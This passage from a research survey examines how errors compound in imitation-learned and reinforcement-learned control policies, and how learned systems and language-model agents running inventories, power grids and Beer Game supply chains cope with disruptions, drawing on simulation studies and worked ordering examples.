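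Small errors can grow because the training data don't show how to correct a deviation. Suppose a deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size each step, but it is unknown whether it also switches sign, from too high to too low. If it keeps its sign, subtracting 0.9 times the deviation removes it at once. If it switches sign, the same correction makes the next deviation 1.8 times as large. A deviation of 0.01 then grows to 1.1 in eight steps, whereas with no correction it would have shrunk to 0.004. An expert who never deviates leaves no record of whether the sign switches. In the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues, every smooth policy that matches the expert in the recorded situations makes one of two possible systems unstable.

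The paper tests this on a simulated system built to be hard. As training went on, the copied policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse in use. A developer watching only that error, which is the usual measure, would have seen steady progress. Random actions did better than every learned policy tested. These are worst cases, though, and the paper also proves that ordinary copying works if the expert's records are spread widely enough around the usual path.

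Robotics researchers had already found that action chunking helps. The policy plans several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this prevents exponential growth in errors if deviations die out without any feedback and the chunks are long enough. The policy then reacts less often to its own errors, and the system has time to settle. If deviations do not die out, chunking is not enough and the records have to change. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances while the expert works and record how the expert responds, which supplies the missing information about recovery.

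*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for much of the benefit of chunking. A chunked policy acts on older observations, which its own mistakes have had less time to distort. On 90 simulated robot tasks, a policy that reacted to the current observation succeeded 68.9% of the time and a chunked policy 89.2%. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, reached 94.0%. In the paper's mathematical model, the worst-case factor over 20 steps is about a million for a policy that reacts to the current observation and 121 for one that acts on observations ten steps old. On a task of hanging up a tool, however, the delayed policy succeeded 51.6% of the time, against 75.2% for chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this gap to the way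 a chunked policy combines predictions from several different delays.

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether deviations die out by inserting small errors into the actions of simulated robots on 12 tasks and tracking the gap between the disturbed run and an undisturbed one. While the robot carried out fixed actions for 24 steps, the gap clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the starting situations in any set of runs. It clearly grew in 3% to 31% of them, and in the rest it did neither. Letting the policy look again at every step rarely made the gap shrink. The gap grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off. These results give little support to the assumption behind chunking, but they do not show errors growing uncontrollably over a whole run either.

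### Which operations resemble which case

Choosing one of three carriers for a load is close to the case that Foster and colleagues analysed, because the options are few, one network makes every choice, and the records show what a dispatcher did. Long runs should then pose no special danger, as long as the dispatcher did not rely on information the model lacks. Language-model agents also choose among discrete options, in their case words, but their training text is not a record of one expert running one shop, so it is hard to argue that the conditions hold for them.

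Order quantities, prices and generator settings are closer to the continuous case, where the outcome depends on whether the surrounding system shrinks or amplifies a deviation. If a firm fixes its orders in advance, a surplus of ten boxes neither grows nor shrinks, so the condition in Zhang and colleagues' proof narrowly fails. Tmall's order-up-to design is safer, because if today's target is ten boxes too high, tomorrow's order is ten boxes smaller. A power grid can make a deviation much worse, because a failed line shifts its load onto neighbouring lines and may overload them too.

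These theorems do not cover policies that learned by trial and error in a simulator, as Tmall's did. Such policies have practised in situations that their own mistakes created. This helps them, but only with mistakes and delays that the simulator reproduces.

All of these results assume that the system works in the same environment that produced its training records. A supplier failure that does not appear in those records breaks that assumption on the first day. If the error rate jumps from 0.001 to 0.1 per step, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 steps rises from 2% to 88%. The number of mistakes the system makes at the start then matters more than how mistakes grow over a long run.

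### Delay that hides earlier decisions

A system can also overreact without making any errors in the sense used so far, if its rule ignores the supply line. People ignore it in the Beer Game, and we can work out the same overreaction by hand for one shop.

A shop's customers normally want 4 units a day, and an order placed in the evening arrives on the fourth morning after. The shop normally ends each day with 4 units on the shelf. Then a road closure stops all deliveries on days 1 to 3, and customers want 8 units on each of those days. Customers who find the shelf empty wait for their goods. When the road opens on day 4, the delayed goods arrive together with that day's normal delivery.

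One ordering rule is an order-up-to rule that counts the supply line and has a target of 20. The other counts only the stock on the shelf. It orders 4 units for normal sales plus whatever would bring the shelf back to 4, and never less than zero. On an ordinary day both rules order 4. In the table, negative stock is the number of units customers are waiting for.

| Day | Demand | Arrives (supply line counted) | Stock | Order | Arrives (supply line ignored) | Stock | Order |
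|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | −4 | 8 | 0 | −4 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | −12 | 8 | 0 | −12 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | −20 | 8 | 0 | −20 | 28 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | −8 | 4 | 16 | −8 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 52 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 0 |
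| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 52 | 0 |

The largest order, 28 units on day 3, is easy to defend that evening. Customers are waiting for 20 units, restocking the shelf takes 4, and the next day's normal sales will take another 4. Demand has been double the usual level for three days. A manager who saw only those facts would probably approve the order, but would not if they also saw that 48 units were already on order, because the orders on days 1, 2 and 3 all include the same eight units missing on day 1.

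From day 1 to day 5, customers wanted 32 units. The rule that counts the supply line ordered 32, and the rule that ignores it ordered 84. The extra 52 units account for the whole difference in stock on day 9, which was 4 units under the first rule and 56 under the second. The larger orders barely reduced waiting, because nothing ordered during the closure could arrive before day 5. Total waiting fell from 48 unit-days to 44, where a unit-day is one unit waited for or stored for one day. Storage over the first three weeks rose from 60 unit-days to 524.

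The shop orders nothing from day 6 to day 21, so the shelf runs empty. Customers are waiting again from day 24 to day 27, although demand has been a steady 4 since day 4. Under the rule, this shortage triggers another round of large orders, and stock climbs to 36.

The two disruptions do not amplify each other here. Under the same rule, stock peaks at 28 with the road closure alone and at 36 with the demand spike alone, which are surpluses of 24 and 32 over the normal level of 4. When both events occur together, the surplus is 52, slightly less than the sum of 56. The combined loss is large because delay produces a large surplus, and the events do not need to interact in any surprising way.

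The order-up-to rule has its own weakness, because it depends on an accurate record of what is on order. If the 12 units held up on the road were lost and nobody deleted them from the record, the rule would still count them. Customers would then be waiting for 8 units every evening, indefinitely, while the rule placed normal orders.

On a day of steady sales, the rule that counts the supply line properly places the same order as the rule that doesn't. A network that copies orders from steady weeks could therefore learn either one, and the records from those weeks can't show which. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem as underspecification. Here, the choice between two equally good fits determines whether the shop ends up with 4 units or 56. It would help to train on days when the supply line is unusually full or to use a formula that always counts it, but not to lower the error rate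 on ordinary days.

### Many copies acting at once

If 100 shops use the rule that ignores the supply line, and the road closure and the demand spike hit all of them, their supplier receives orders for 2,800 units on day 3 instead of the usual 400. From day 6 to day 21 it receives none. Independent buyers would also have made mistakes, but different ones. Suppose each shop's order is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 units. The total error for 100 shops then has a standard deviation of 100 units if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and 1,000 units if every shop makes the same error.

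Identical policies can also cause harm together when each one's decision is right on its own. A navigation system that sends one van down a quiet side road saves that van ten minutes. If it sends a thousand vans there based on the same traffic data, the road jams, even though the advice would have been sound for any one van alone. Testing a single copy would not reveal the problem, because the harm occurs only when many copies act at once.

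The same thing can happen to the fallback. Suppose a firm runs 3,000 machines, and each requests human help about once in ten hours. The staff receive 300 requests an hour and can answer 600. If a disruption triples the rate to 900 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours it reaches 600, and the next request waits an hour for an answer. Once the disruption ends and the rate returns to 300 an hour, the staff need two more hours to clear the queue. The backlog grows even faster if the machines repeat any request that has gone unanswered for half an hour, because every request sent after the first hour of the disruption waits longer than that and produces a duplicate.

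Each machine in this example detected that it needed help and requested it. Better calibration would not shorten the queue of requests, and a more cautious policy would lengthen it. The firm's plan for unusual conditions relied on machines getting into difficulty at different times, but a shared cause puts them in difficulty together, as the San Francisco blackout did on real streets.

### Perrow and the problem of tight coupling

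The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which starts from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow classified systems by their complexity and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with little spare time, stock or staff to absorb a problem. Perrow argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into a large one that nobody could have foreseen, and that adding safety devices may increase the risk by adding complexity. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even when no one is careless.

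The theory fits learned systems well in some respects. In the ordering example, the failure builds up unseen in the supply line, and the shelf holds only one day's stock to absorb it. Using one policy at many sites also couples them more tightly, even if no goods or messages pass between them.

Critics object that the theory predicts very little. Perrow offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. A prediction that an accident will happen "sooner or later" is also compatible with any accident record. The safety researcher Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that the theory applies to only a small class of accidents and that its central terms are too vague to test. A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which look complex and tightly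 coupled, and found that they ran for long periods with very few serious accidents. The group credited training, redundancy and a habit of reporting small errors. Defenders of Perrow can correctly answer that a long quiet period does not rule out a disaster, but this answer tends to support the critics' objection that the theory predicts very little.

Part of the idea becomes testable if "coupling" is defined as something a firm can count. In the help-desk example, it is the gap between the number of requests that arrive during a shared disruption and the number that staff can answer. If staff can answer 600 requests an hour, a two-hour disruption ends with a one-hour wait. At 750 an hour, it ends with a backlog of 300 requests and a 24-minute wait, and at 900 there is no backlog.

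## Simulation experiments: trained policies in inventories and power grids

In a simulator, researchers can train a policy by reinforcement learning, cause a disruption on a chosen day, and test the policy and a fixed rule on the same demand and missed deliveries. In several such experiments, the learned policy performed much better than the fixed rule. In most of them, the policy had been trained on many disruptions of the same kind.

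### Demand that switches without warning

*Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand* (Haines and Baisa, 2026) reports one of the clearest successes for learned policies. It simulates a shop that sells one product, with demand averaging 5 units a day in quiet periods and 25 in busy ones. There is a 3% chance each day of switching between the two, so a period lasts about 33 days on average. The policy is not told which kind of period it is in. Customers leave if the product is out of stock.

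The study compared two neural networks with a fixed rule. One network takes in the stock, the supply line and the last five days' demand. The other also has a memory, which carries forward a summary of the run so far. When stock plus the supply line falls to a lower limit, the fixed rule orders enough to raise the total to an upper limit. Haines and Baisa searched for the best pair of limits at each lead time.

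A formula turns each day's profit into a score between −1 and 1. The table gives total scores over 5,000 days, averaged over 30 runs in which every policy faced the same demand. For scale, a policy that never ordered would score about −1,400, and one that met all demand without holding any stock would score about 2,000.

| Lead time in days | Network with memory | Network without memory | Tuned fixed rule |
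|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,738 | 1,724 | 1,625 |
| 3 | 1,185 | 1,004 | 771 |
| 6 | 777 | 431 | 137 |
| 10 | 329 | 151 | −201 |

Every policy does worse with a long lead time, because an order placed in a quiet spell may arrive in a busy one. The fixed rule does worst because it has to use the same pair of limits in both. With a ten-day lead time, the best upper limit was 75 units, so the rule can order only about 75 units in any ten days, or 7.5 a day, while customers want 15 a day on average. It can meet demand in quiet spells but loses most of the sales in busy ones.

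Two features of the experiment favoured the networks. They had trained on five million days of this demand, including about 150,000 switches, so a switch was an ordinary event. No order could exceed 40 units, a limit that Haines and Baisa say constrains the fixed rule most. Haines and Baisa trained only one network of each type per lead time, and some were still improving when training stopped.

The value of memory is also doubtful. Averages of 5 and 25 are so far apart that one day's demand identifies the spell more than 99% of the time, and the network without memory is given five days of demand, so memory can add very little information about demand. The gap between 329 and 151 may be due more to incomplete training, since the network without memory was the furthest from finished at ten days.

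A shopkeeper could use the same information by keeping two pairs of limits and switching between them when demand jumps. Haines and Baisa suggest such a rule for future work. Until someone tests it, we know that adapting to current demand conditions helps, but not whether this requires a neural network.

### Shocks to demand and supply

Cho and colleagues compared learning with a rule that does adapt. In their used-car simulation, the order-up-to rule re-estimates demand from recent sales and adjusts its target. Prices either stay at 30% above the car's cost or come from a learned policy. During a supply shock, suppliers fill only part of each order and may deliver late. A demand shock changes the number of customers and the types of car they want. The learned policies keep learning throughout the run, so they train on data from each shock while it is still happening.

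When only supply failed, the order-up-to rule with learned prices earned $628 million over the run and the system that learned both prices and restocking earned $609 million, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In the last five periods of a shock, the rule with learned prices earned $250,000 a period and the fully learned system earned $223,000. Better ordering helps little while suppliers cannot fill the orders. But late in the recovery, the fully learned system had the highest profit of any system, at $322,000 a period.

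When demand and supply failed together, the fully learned system earned the highest profit both at the end of the shock ($245,000 a period) and late in the recovery ($341,000). But its profit fell to $109,000 in the first five periods after the shock, a drop that a test stopped at the end of the shock would not have shown.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a much longer shock to both demand and supply, lasting 300 periods. The table shows how much profit each kind of learning added per period.

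| Source of extra profit | During the shock | In recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to set prices | $42,900 | $38,700 |
| Learning to restock | $15,100 | $30,500 |
| Further gain from learning both together | $14,200 | $53,400 |

The $14,200 could be due to chance, but the $53,400 is a clear effect. Restocking matters more in recovery because suppliers are filling orders again and the dealer has to rebuild its stock.

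With fixed prices, learned restocking earned only 5% more than the order-up-to rule during the long shock. The networks had a far larger lead over the fixed rule in the shop simulation, where the rule could not change its limits. The two simulations differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that part of the apparent advantage of learning comes from updating.

The learned policies also had a long time to learn. Seasons in the simulation repeat every 52 periods, so each period is about a week. On that scale, the long shock lasted nearly six years, and the policies had almost nine years to settle before the researchers began counting profits. A dealer facing a three-week port closure could learn much less from it before it ended.

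Training a policy on many disruptions does not guarantee that it will be good. Li, Cheng and Han (2026), in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, simulated a firm with two suppliers. The regular one takes four periods to deliver, and a more expensive one delivers at once. Each unit that a customer is waiting for costs the firm 495 per period. In the harder version of the task, the policy trains on disruptions to demand and supply that persist once they start, and it has no direct information about how likely they are in a given run.

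The researchers trained policies with nine existing methods, five times each. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, four runs ended with costs between 70 and 76. The fifth, which differed only in its random seed, ended with a cost of about 67,000. Across the nine methods, 24 of 45 runs collapsed, which the paper defines as ending with a cost above 1,010. Disruptions cannot be the only cause, because 12 of 45 runs also collapsed in a version without them. The paper's own method, which simulates the long-run results of possible orders during training, had costs between 70 and 75 in all five runs that started from scratch on the harder version.

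A firm would notice a cost of 67,000 in the first test and discard the policy, so these collapses are not the kind of failure at issue here. But they show how much can depend on a single training run, and Haines and Baisa had only one for each case. Li and colleagues compared learning methods only with one another, so we can't tell whether a fixed rule would have done better. They also give costs for whole runs, without separating disruption from recovery.

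*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) trained an ordering policy on monthly demand that was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, then tested it on demand that followed a different pattern. One test made months with a demand of 0 or 1 more common, so that at a moderate setting they made up 34% of the total instead of 12%. The ordinary policy earned the most when the change was small, but its reward fell quickly as the change grew. Policies trained for the worst case within a range of possible conditions then did better. All of these policies were learned, so the difference came from what their training had prepared them for.

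### Running a power grid

The best-known test of learned control on power grids is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that ran from 2019 to 2023. Each competitor submitted an agent, a program that operates a simulated grid of power stations, customers and the lines between them. The goal was to avoid a blackout for as long as possible.

Fabrizio (2025) explains in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that most blackouts in the simulator start with an overloaded line. When a line carries too much current, the simulator disconnects it, and the rest of the grid may be unable to supply everyone. Suppose three identical lines carry 240 megawatts to a city, 80 each, and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 120 each. Unless the agent reduces their load in time, they disconnect too, in what engineers call a cascade, and the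 city loses power.

An agent can switch lines on and off, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change how much each power station generates. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) reports nearly 70,000 possible switching actions on a grid with 36 substations. The agent cannot act on the same equipment too often or immediately reconnect a line that has failed. Lines also go out of service for maintenance, and a program called the opponent cuts heavily loaded lines at random times. The opponent is part of the simulated environment, so agents can practise against it.

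Learned agents have done well under these rules. Chauhan and colleagues report that their agent scored 61.5 on one 2020 competition, against 22.5 for a hand-written expert system and 0 for doing nothing. On another, their agent scored 96.4, while the expert system and doing nothing both scored about 50. Their agent is only partly learned, however. A hand-written rule leaves the grid as it is while all lines are within safe limits, and the neural network chooses among 240 preselected actions only when a line is outside those limits.

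Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, note that systems without reinforcement learning have also taken several top-three places in the competitions. They tested their own agent on a smaller grid with 14 substations. Before acting, the agent simulates sequences of actions to look for one that keeps the grid running. On average, it kept the grid running for 98.4% of a four-week run, compared with 91.8% for the best agent that did not look ahead and 10.5% for doing nothing. The test used new patterns of supply and demand, but they came from the same source as the training patterns.

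Much of that success may come from simulating ahead. With no learned component guiding its search, the agent still survived about 90% of the run. Simulating ahead is a large advantage on a power grid, where the equations are known, but it would be harder to do in a business that depends on the decisions of suppliers and customers.

### Losing a line

The early competition winners were fragile. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, tested one on a 36-substation grid where a full run lasts 864 five-minute steps, or three days. Without outages, it kept the grid running for 738 steps on average. When they cut a randomly chosen line about every four hours, it lasted 65 steps.

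The researchers also trained an adversary, a second policy rewarded for making the first perform badly. The adversary learned which lines to cut, and the standard agent survived 46 steps against it. The researchers then trained more copies of the agent while cutting lines, chosen either at random or by the adversary. The table shows the average number of steps each agent survived.

| Cuts during training | Test without cuts | Test with random cuts | Test against the adversary |
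|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Chosen by the adversary | 864 | 308 | 333 |

In one example, the line between stations 9 and 10 was cut on two grids, one run by the standard agent and the other by the agent trained against the adversary. One step later, another line on the standard agent's grid was overloaded, while the other agent had spread the power more evenly. The standard agent's grid became unstable at step 6, half an hour after the cut, and soon blacked out, but the other grid kept running. This looks like compounding error, since the standard agent's poor first response left it with a harder problem at every later step.

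Training against the adversary raised the agent's average survival time under attack from just under four hours to a little over a day, but did not make it safe. The tests also left out lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout, so they covered only outages that an agent had some chance of surviving. The training did not worsen the agent's performance on ordinary days, and it survived every undisturbed run to the end.

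Random cuts in training were far less useful, perhaps because they rarely create a hard problem. Pan and colleagues observe that a random cut typically overloads no other line. Some exposure to outages is evidently not enough, because when they tested the winner of a competition in which an opponent already cut lines, its performance fell from 864 steps to 104 when random lines failed.

Other studies found much smaller losses. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes agents that learned to keep line loads down while limiting how often they switched equipment and how far they departed from the normal layout. With no outages, they survived 94.8% of the run, compared with 97.7% with up to two random outages a day and 90.3% with up to four. These outages were not chosen to do harm, and they were less frequent than in the tests by Pan and colleagues,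 which had nearly six a day.

Peter and Korkali (2024) simulated conditions closer to a compound event in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They removed one to five lines at the start, raised demand by 25%, and let an opponent cut more lines at every step. Their agent uses one learned policy for ordinary conditions and another when any line nears its limit. With this agent, the grid survived an average of 95 steps after one initial failure and 99 after five. Without an agent, it survived 70 steps after one failure and less than one after five.

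Those figures are hard to take at face value because the agent survived slightly longer as the grid lost more lines, which should have made the grid harder to run. Doing nothing is also a weak comparison, since even a simple rule that reconnects lines when possible might have closed much of the gap.

### Outages absent from training

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained agents on an ordinary 14-substation grid and then forced a line out of service. A standard learned policy survived 164 of 200 steps on average under normal conditions, but failed within about 50 steps after the outage. In Malik's preferred design, a learned policy proposes an action and a separate program simulates its effect on the grid. If the action would overload a line, the program replaces it with a safer one. This system survived all 200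 steps in the outage tests without retraining.

The check works on an unfamiliar outage because it calculates the result from the physics of the grid, regardless of the policy's training. It also produces a warning, which an ordinary policy lacks. When Malik added it to the standard policy, the check rejected many of the proposed actions after an outage. An operator could treat a sudden rise in rejections as a reason to intervene.

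However, the contrast may exaggerate the benefit. The standard policy was probably poor from the start, since Zetto and colleagues found that doing nothing keeps a 14-substation grid running for 847 steps on average in the same simulator. Malik's runs also lasted less than 17 hours of simulated time, and there were only 20 outage tests.

*Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trained a model to plan the cheapest generator settings for a power grid, but not to control the grid step by step. The model was trained on intact grids and tested on grids with one component missing. In that test, the costs of its plans differed from the best possible by about as much as those of a standard simplified calculation, which is typically 3% to 4% off. The plans also broke the grid's physical limits by more than they had on intact grids. This error is more dangerous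 than the modest decline in cost performance, and checking only the cost would miss it.

*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (2026) tested three large models trained on many grids. The training data included grids with a line removed, but none with a line added. Adding a line caused larger errors than removing one, even though an extra line often helps a real grid. All three models also performed worse when demand went beyond the training range.

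On entirely new grids, the three models did worse than the standard simplified calculation. A model could fail even when every property the researchers measured was within the range of its training grids. Checking each property separately would therefore have given no warning, as with a compound event made of two moderate disturbances.

### How much depends on practice

These results suggest that whether a disruption was in training matters more than whether the policy was learned. Networks beat a fixed rule on demand switches that had occurred about 150,000 times in their training. Reinforcement learning failed when demand shifted in a way that was absent from its training. Two grid agents of the same design survived 46 and 333 steps against the same adversary, and they differed mainly in their training.

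Some of the evidence goes against this claim. Li and colleagues included disruptions in training, but more than half of the runs with existing methods still collapsed. In the used-car simulation, learned restocking could learn from each shock, yet when only supply failed, it earned just 2% more than the order-up-to rule if prices were fixed and no more if prices were learned. The grid agents that practised on random cuts did no better against the adversary than those with no practice. Training on an outage seems to help mainly when it is hard in the same way as the one in use.

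Malik's result is a different kind of exception, because the system coped with an outage it had not trained on. It could test each action in an accurate simulator that accounted for the missing line. A replenishment system has no equations for predicting when a failed supplier will resume shipping, so it is harder to build a simulator that could substitute for training there.

None of these experiments tests the claim directly. A direct test would compare a learned policy trained on a disruption, one trained without it, and a rule that updates itself, all during the same event. Haines and Baisa tested only demand that was in training, and Pan and colleagues did not include a hand-written rule. There is good evidence that relevant training can make a large difference to a learned policy, but the comparison with rules still depends on results from different simulations.

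## Simulation experiments: language-model agents running supply chains and shops

A firm can put a language-model agent in charge of ordering without training it on the firm's records or in a simulator. Each day the agent reads a description of the business and replies with an order. It can also use written information, such as a storm warning, that an ordinary ordering rule cannot. The agent's training distribution is hard to describe, so researchers have to run it to find out how it handles unusual conditions.

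Two of the four most detailed studies, all from 2026, put agents through a disruption. The other two included no major disruption, but they are needed to interpret the rest. If an agent sometimes does badly in calm conditions, a bad result during a disruption may have another cause.

### The same game thirty times

Long and colleagues gave all four roles in the Beer Game to copies of one language model and compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged $728. Its average fell to $652, 80% below the students', when the researchers capped each agent's spending and told it what customers were buying that week. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 without these changes, and the older GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093.

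A few very expensive teams raise the students' average, which makes the agents look better than they were. The median student team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's average, and the best team spent $696, less than Qwen's average without help. Long and colleagues also compared the agents only with people. In a different version of the game, Sterman found that a simple ordering rule cost about a tenth as much as human teams did, so an 80% saving over people does not show that the agents would beat a good rule.

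The averages also hide some very bad runs. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand, instructions and settings every time.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

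Customer demand followed the classroom game's pattern in every run, with a single rise in week 5, and nothing unusual happened in the expensive runs. Student teams' costs varied even more, from $1,583 to $14,755 over 25 weeks, excluding one team that spent almost $80,000. But those teams were different groups of people, whereas the same model with the same instructions produced both the $8,644 run and the much cheaper ones. A firm that tested GPT-5 mini only once could easily misjudge how much the model's decisions would cost.

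Long and colleagues call this growing instability agent bullwhip. Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which occurs within a single run, it concerns how much the order for one particular week differs between runs that should be identical. For a company k in week t, the paper defines the ratio

Ψ = variance across runs of company k's order in week t ÷ variance across runs of its customer's order in week t

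A ratio above 1 means the instability grows as orders move up the chain. If the retailer's orders in week 15 have a standard deviation of 2 cases across runs and the wholesaler's have a standard deviation of 6, the ratio of their variances is 36 ÷ 4 = 9. The term also covers instability that grows over time within one company.

In Qwen's runs, the retailer's orders were nearly the same every time, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences between runs also widened as the game went on. This is compounding error again, because an early order that is slightly too large changes the stock and the supply line, which in turn affect later orders.

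To check whether the rise in demand caused the instability, the researchers had customers buy exactly four cases every week. Orders still differed widely between runs, mostly in the later weeks and at the companies farthest from the customer. Agent bullwhip can therefore occur without any unusual event, even when demand is constant.

### Voting, spending limits and further training

A language model generates its words partly at random, so Long and colleagues tried to make its orders more consistent by sampling several answers for each order and using the most common one. With either 10 or 100 answers per order, orders varied about as much between runs as before, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

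According to the paper, voting removes random errors around a sound answer, but these models have no sound ordering rule. They overreact to unfilled orders and neglect the supply line, so all 100 answers can contain the same mistake. That explains why the orders stayed poor, but not why the runs differed, since every run would share the mistake.

For the differences, the paper offers a mathematical argument that the chain magnifies whatever variation is left after the vote. It assumes that each company uses an order-up-to rule and updates its demand forecast every week. The variance across runs then grows at each level by a factor of at least

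Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, and λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 5 and λ = 0.2, the factor is about 4.1, which compounds to about 69 over the three steps from retailer to factory. If voting removed 90% of the variance in the retailer's orders, the factory's orders would still have nearly seven times the variance that the retailer's orders had before the vote. The exact figures matter less than the growth, because the calculation allows negative orders, which a real company cannot place.

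Capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand worked much better than voting, because the cap stops an agent from placing one huge order after another. The researchers also trained the model further with reinforcement learning. The model played several games at once, and training made a decision more likely if it led to lower costs than the same company's decisions in the same week of the other games, and less likely if it led to higher costs. All four companies used the same model and learned from one another's games.

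| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| With the spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| After shared training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The limit reduced the variation as much as the training did, and it needs no access to the model's internals. However, the researchers set it knowing how much customers would buy, whereas a firm would have to use a forecast. If demand then doubled for the whole period, a limit of twice the forecast would leave nothing for rebuilding stock. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a strict limit can block a proper response to a real shock. In a crisis, such a limit could replace excess stock with shortages.

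One encouraging result is that the trained model coped with a change that its training games did not contain. Demand varied around a constant average in each training game, but doubled in week 5 of the test. The change was mild, however, because weeks with demand for four cases and weeks with demand for eight were both common enough in training.

Training a separate model for each company on that company's own costs gave worse results than no training. The paper attributes this to the lack of information about costs in the whole chain. But the main results came from training one shared model, and there too each decision was scored by the later costs of the company that made it. Sharing one model therefore seems to be the more important difference. Independent firms would find it hard to share a model, because each would have to pool its experience with its suppliers and customers.

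Telling the agents current customer demand lowered costs for all four models tested, by 7% to 38%. Information about stock positions and the supply line helped little and often made the order swings worse. Better information about the supply line may therefore not be enough to stop agents from neglecting it.

### Warnings of a typhoon

Joo and colleagues tested whether agents can use advance warning of a disruption. In their simulation, an overseas factory ships goods through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Copies of the same model run all four companies for 40 days, and each agent can see only its own company. All of them receive the same messages:

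- On day 11, a warning gives a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port.
- On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%.
- On day 16, the port authority announces its decision.
- If the port closes, it stays closed from day 17 to day 19. After that it handles at most five units a day, one more than the normal four, so the 12 delayed units take 12 days to clear.

The stated probabilities are accurate, so when the update gives a 70% chance of closure, the port closes 70% of the time. Because an order takes four days to arrive, the importer has only days 11 and 12 to order goods that will get through before a closure.

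For comparison, the researchers gave an order-up-to rule a buffer, an addition to the target stock that depends on the warning:

buffer = k × probability of closure × 3 days × 4 units a day

With k = 1, the buffer equals the expected shortage, which is 6 units at 50% and 8.4 at 70%. The best setting tested was k = 0.5 with a buffer only at the importer, which lowered the chain's average cost by 6.3 over 1,000 simulated sequences of customer demand. The full buffer left the cost roughly unchanged, and one four times as large raised it by 110.9.

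The buffer's location matters as much as its size. When all four companies added the full buffer, the cost rose by 62.8. The retailer and wholesaler drew goods away from the importer just before the port closure cut off the importer's supply. The possible benefit of a warning to a chain like this one is therefore much smaller than the possible harm.

The agents faced ten of the 1,000 demand sequences, with and without warnings. The extra orders in the table cover the whole chain from day 11 to day 15, in cases where the update raised the chance of closure to 70%.

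| Who placed the orders | Cost with the port open and no warning | Effect of the warnings on average cost | Extra units ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule, k = 0.5 | 593 | −7.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26.3 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +61.9 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169.4 | 33.1 |

The warnings raised the average cost of all four chains run by agents. Only the increases for the Opus and Sonnet chains are distinguishable from zero, and those two chains did worse with the warnings on all ten demand sequences. The Terra chain did worse on five and the Sol chain on seven. The fixed rule's gain of 7.8 on ten sequences could also be due to chance, but its similar gain over 1,000 sequences could not.

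Each agent had to give a one-sentence reason for every order. On day 11, the Sonnet retailer wrote that a possible port closure justified "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer". The retailer's goods do not come directly through the port, and its buffer comes out of stock that the importer will soon need, but most managers would accept the reason as written.

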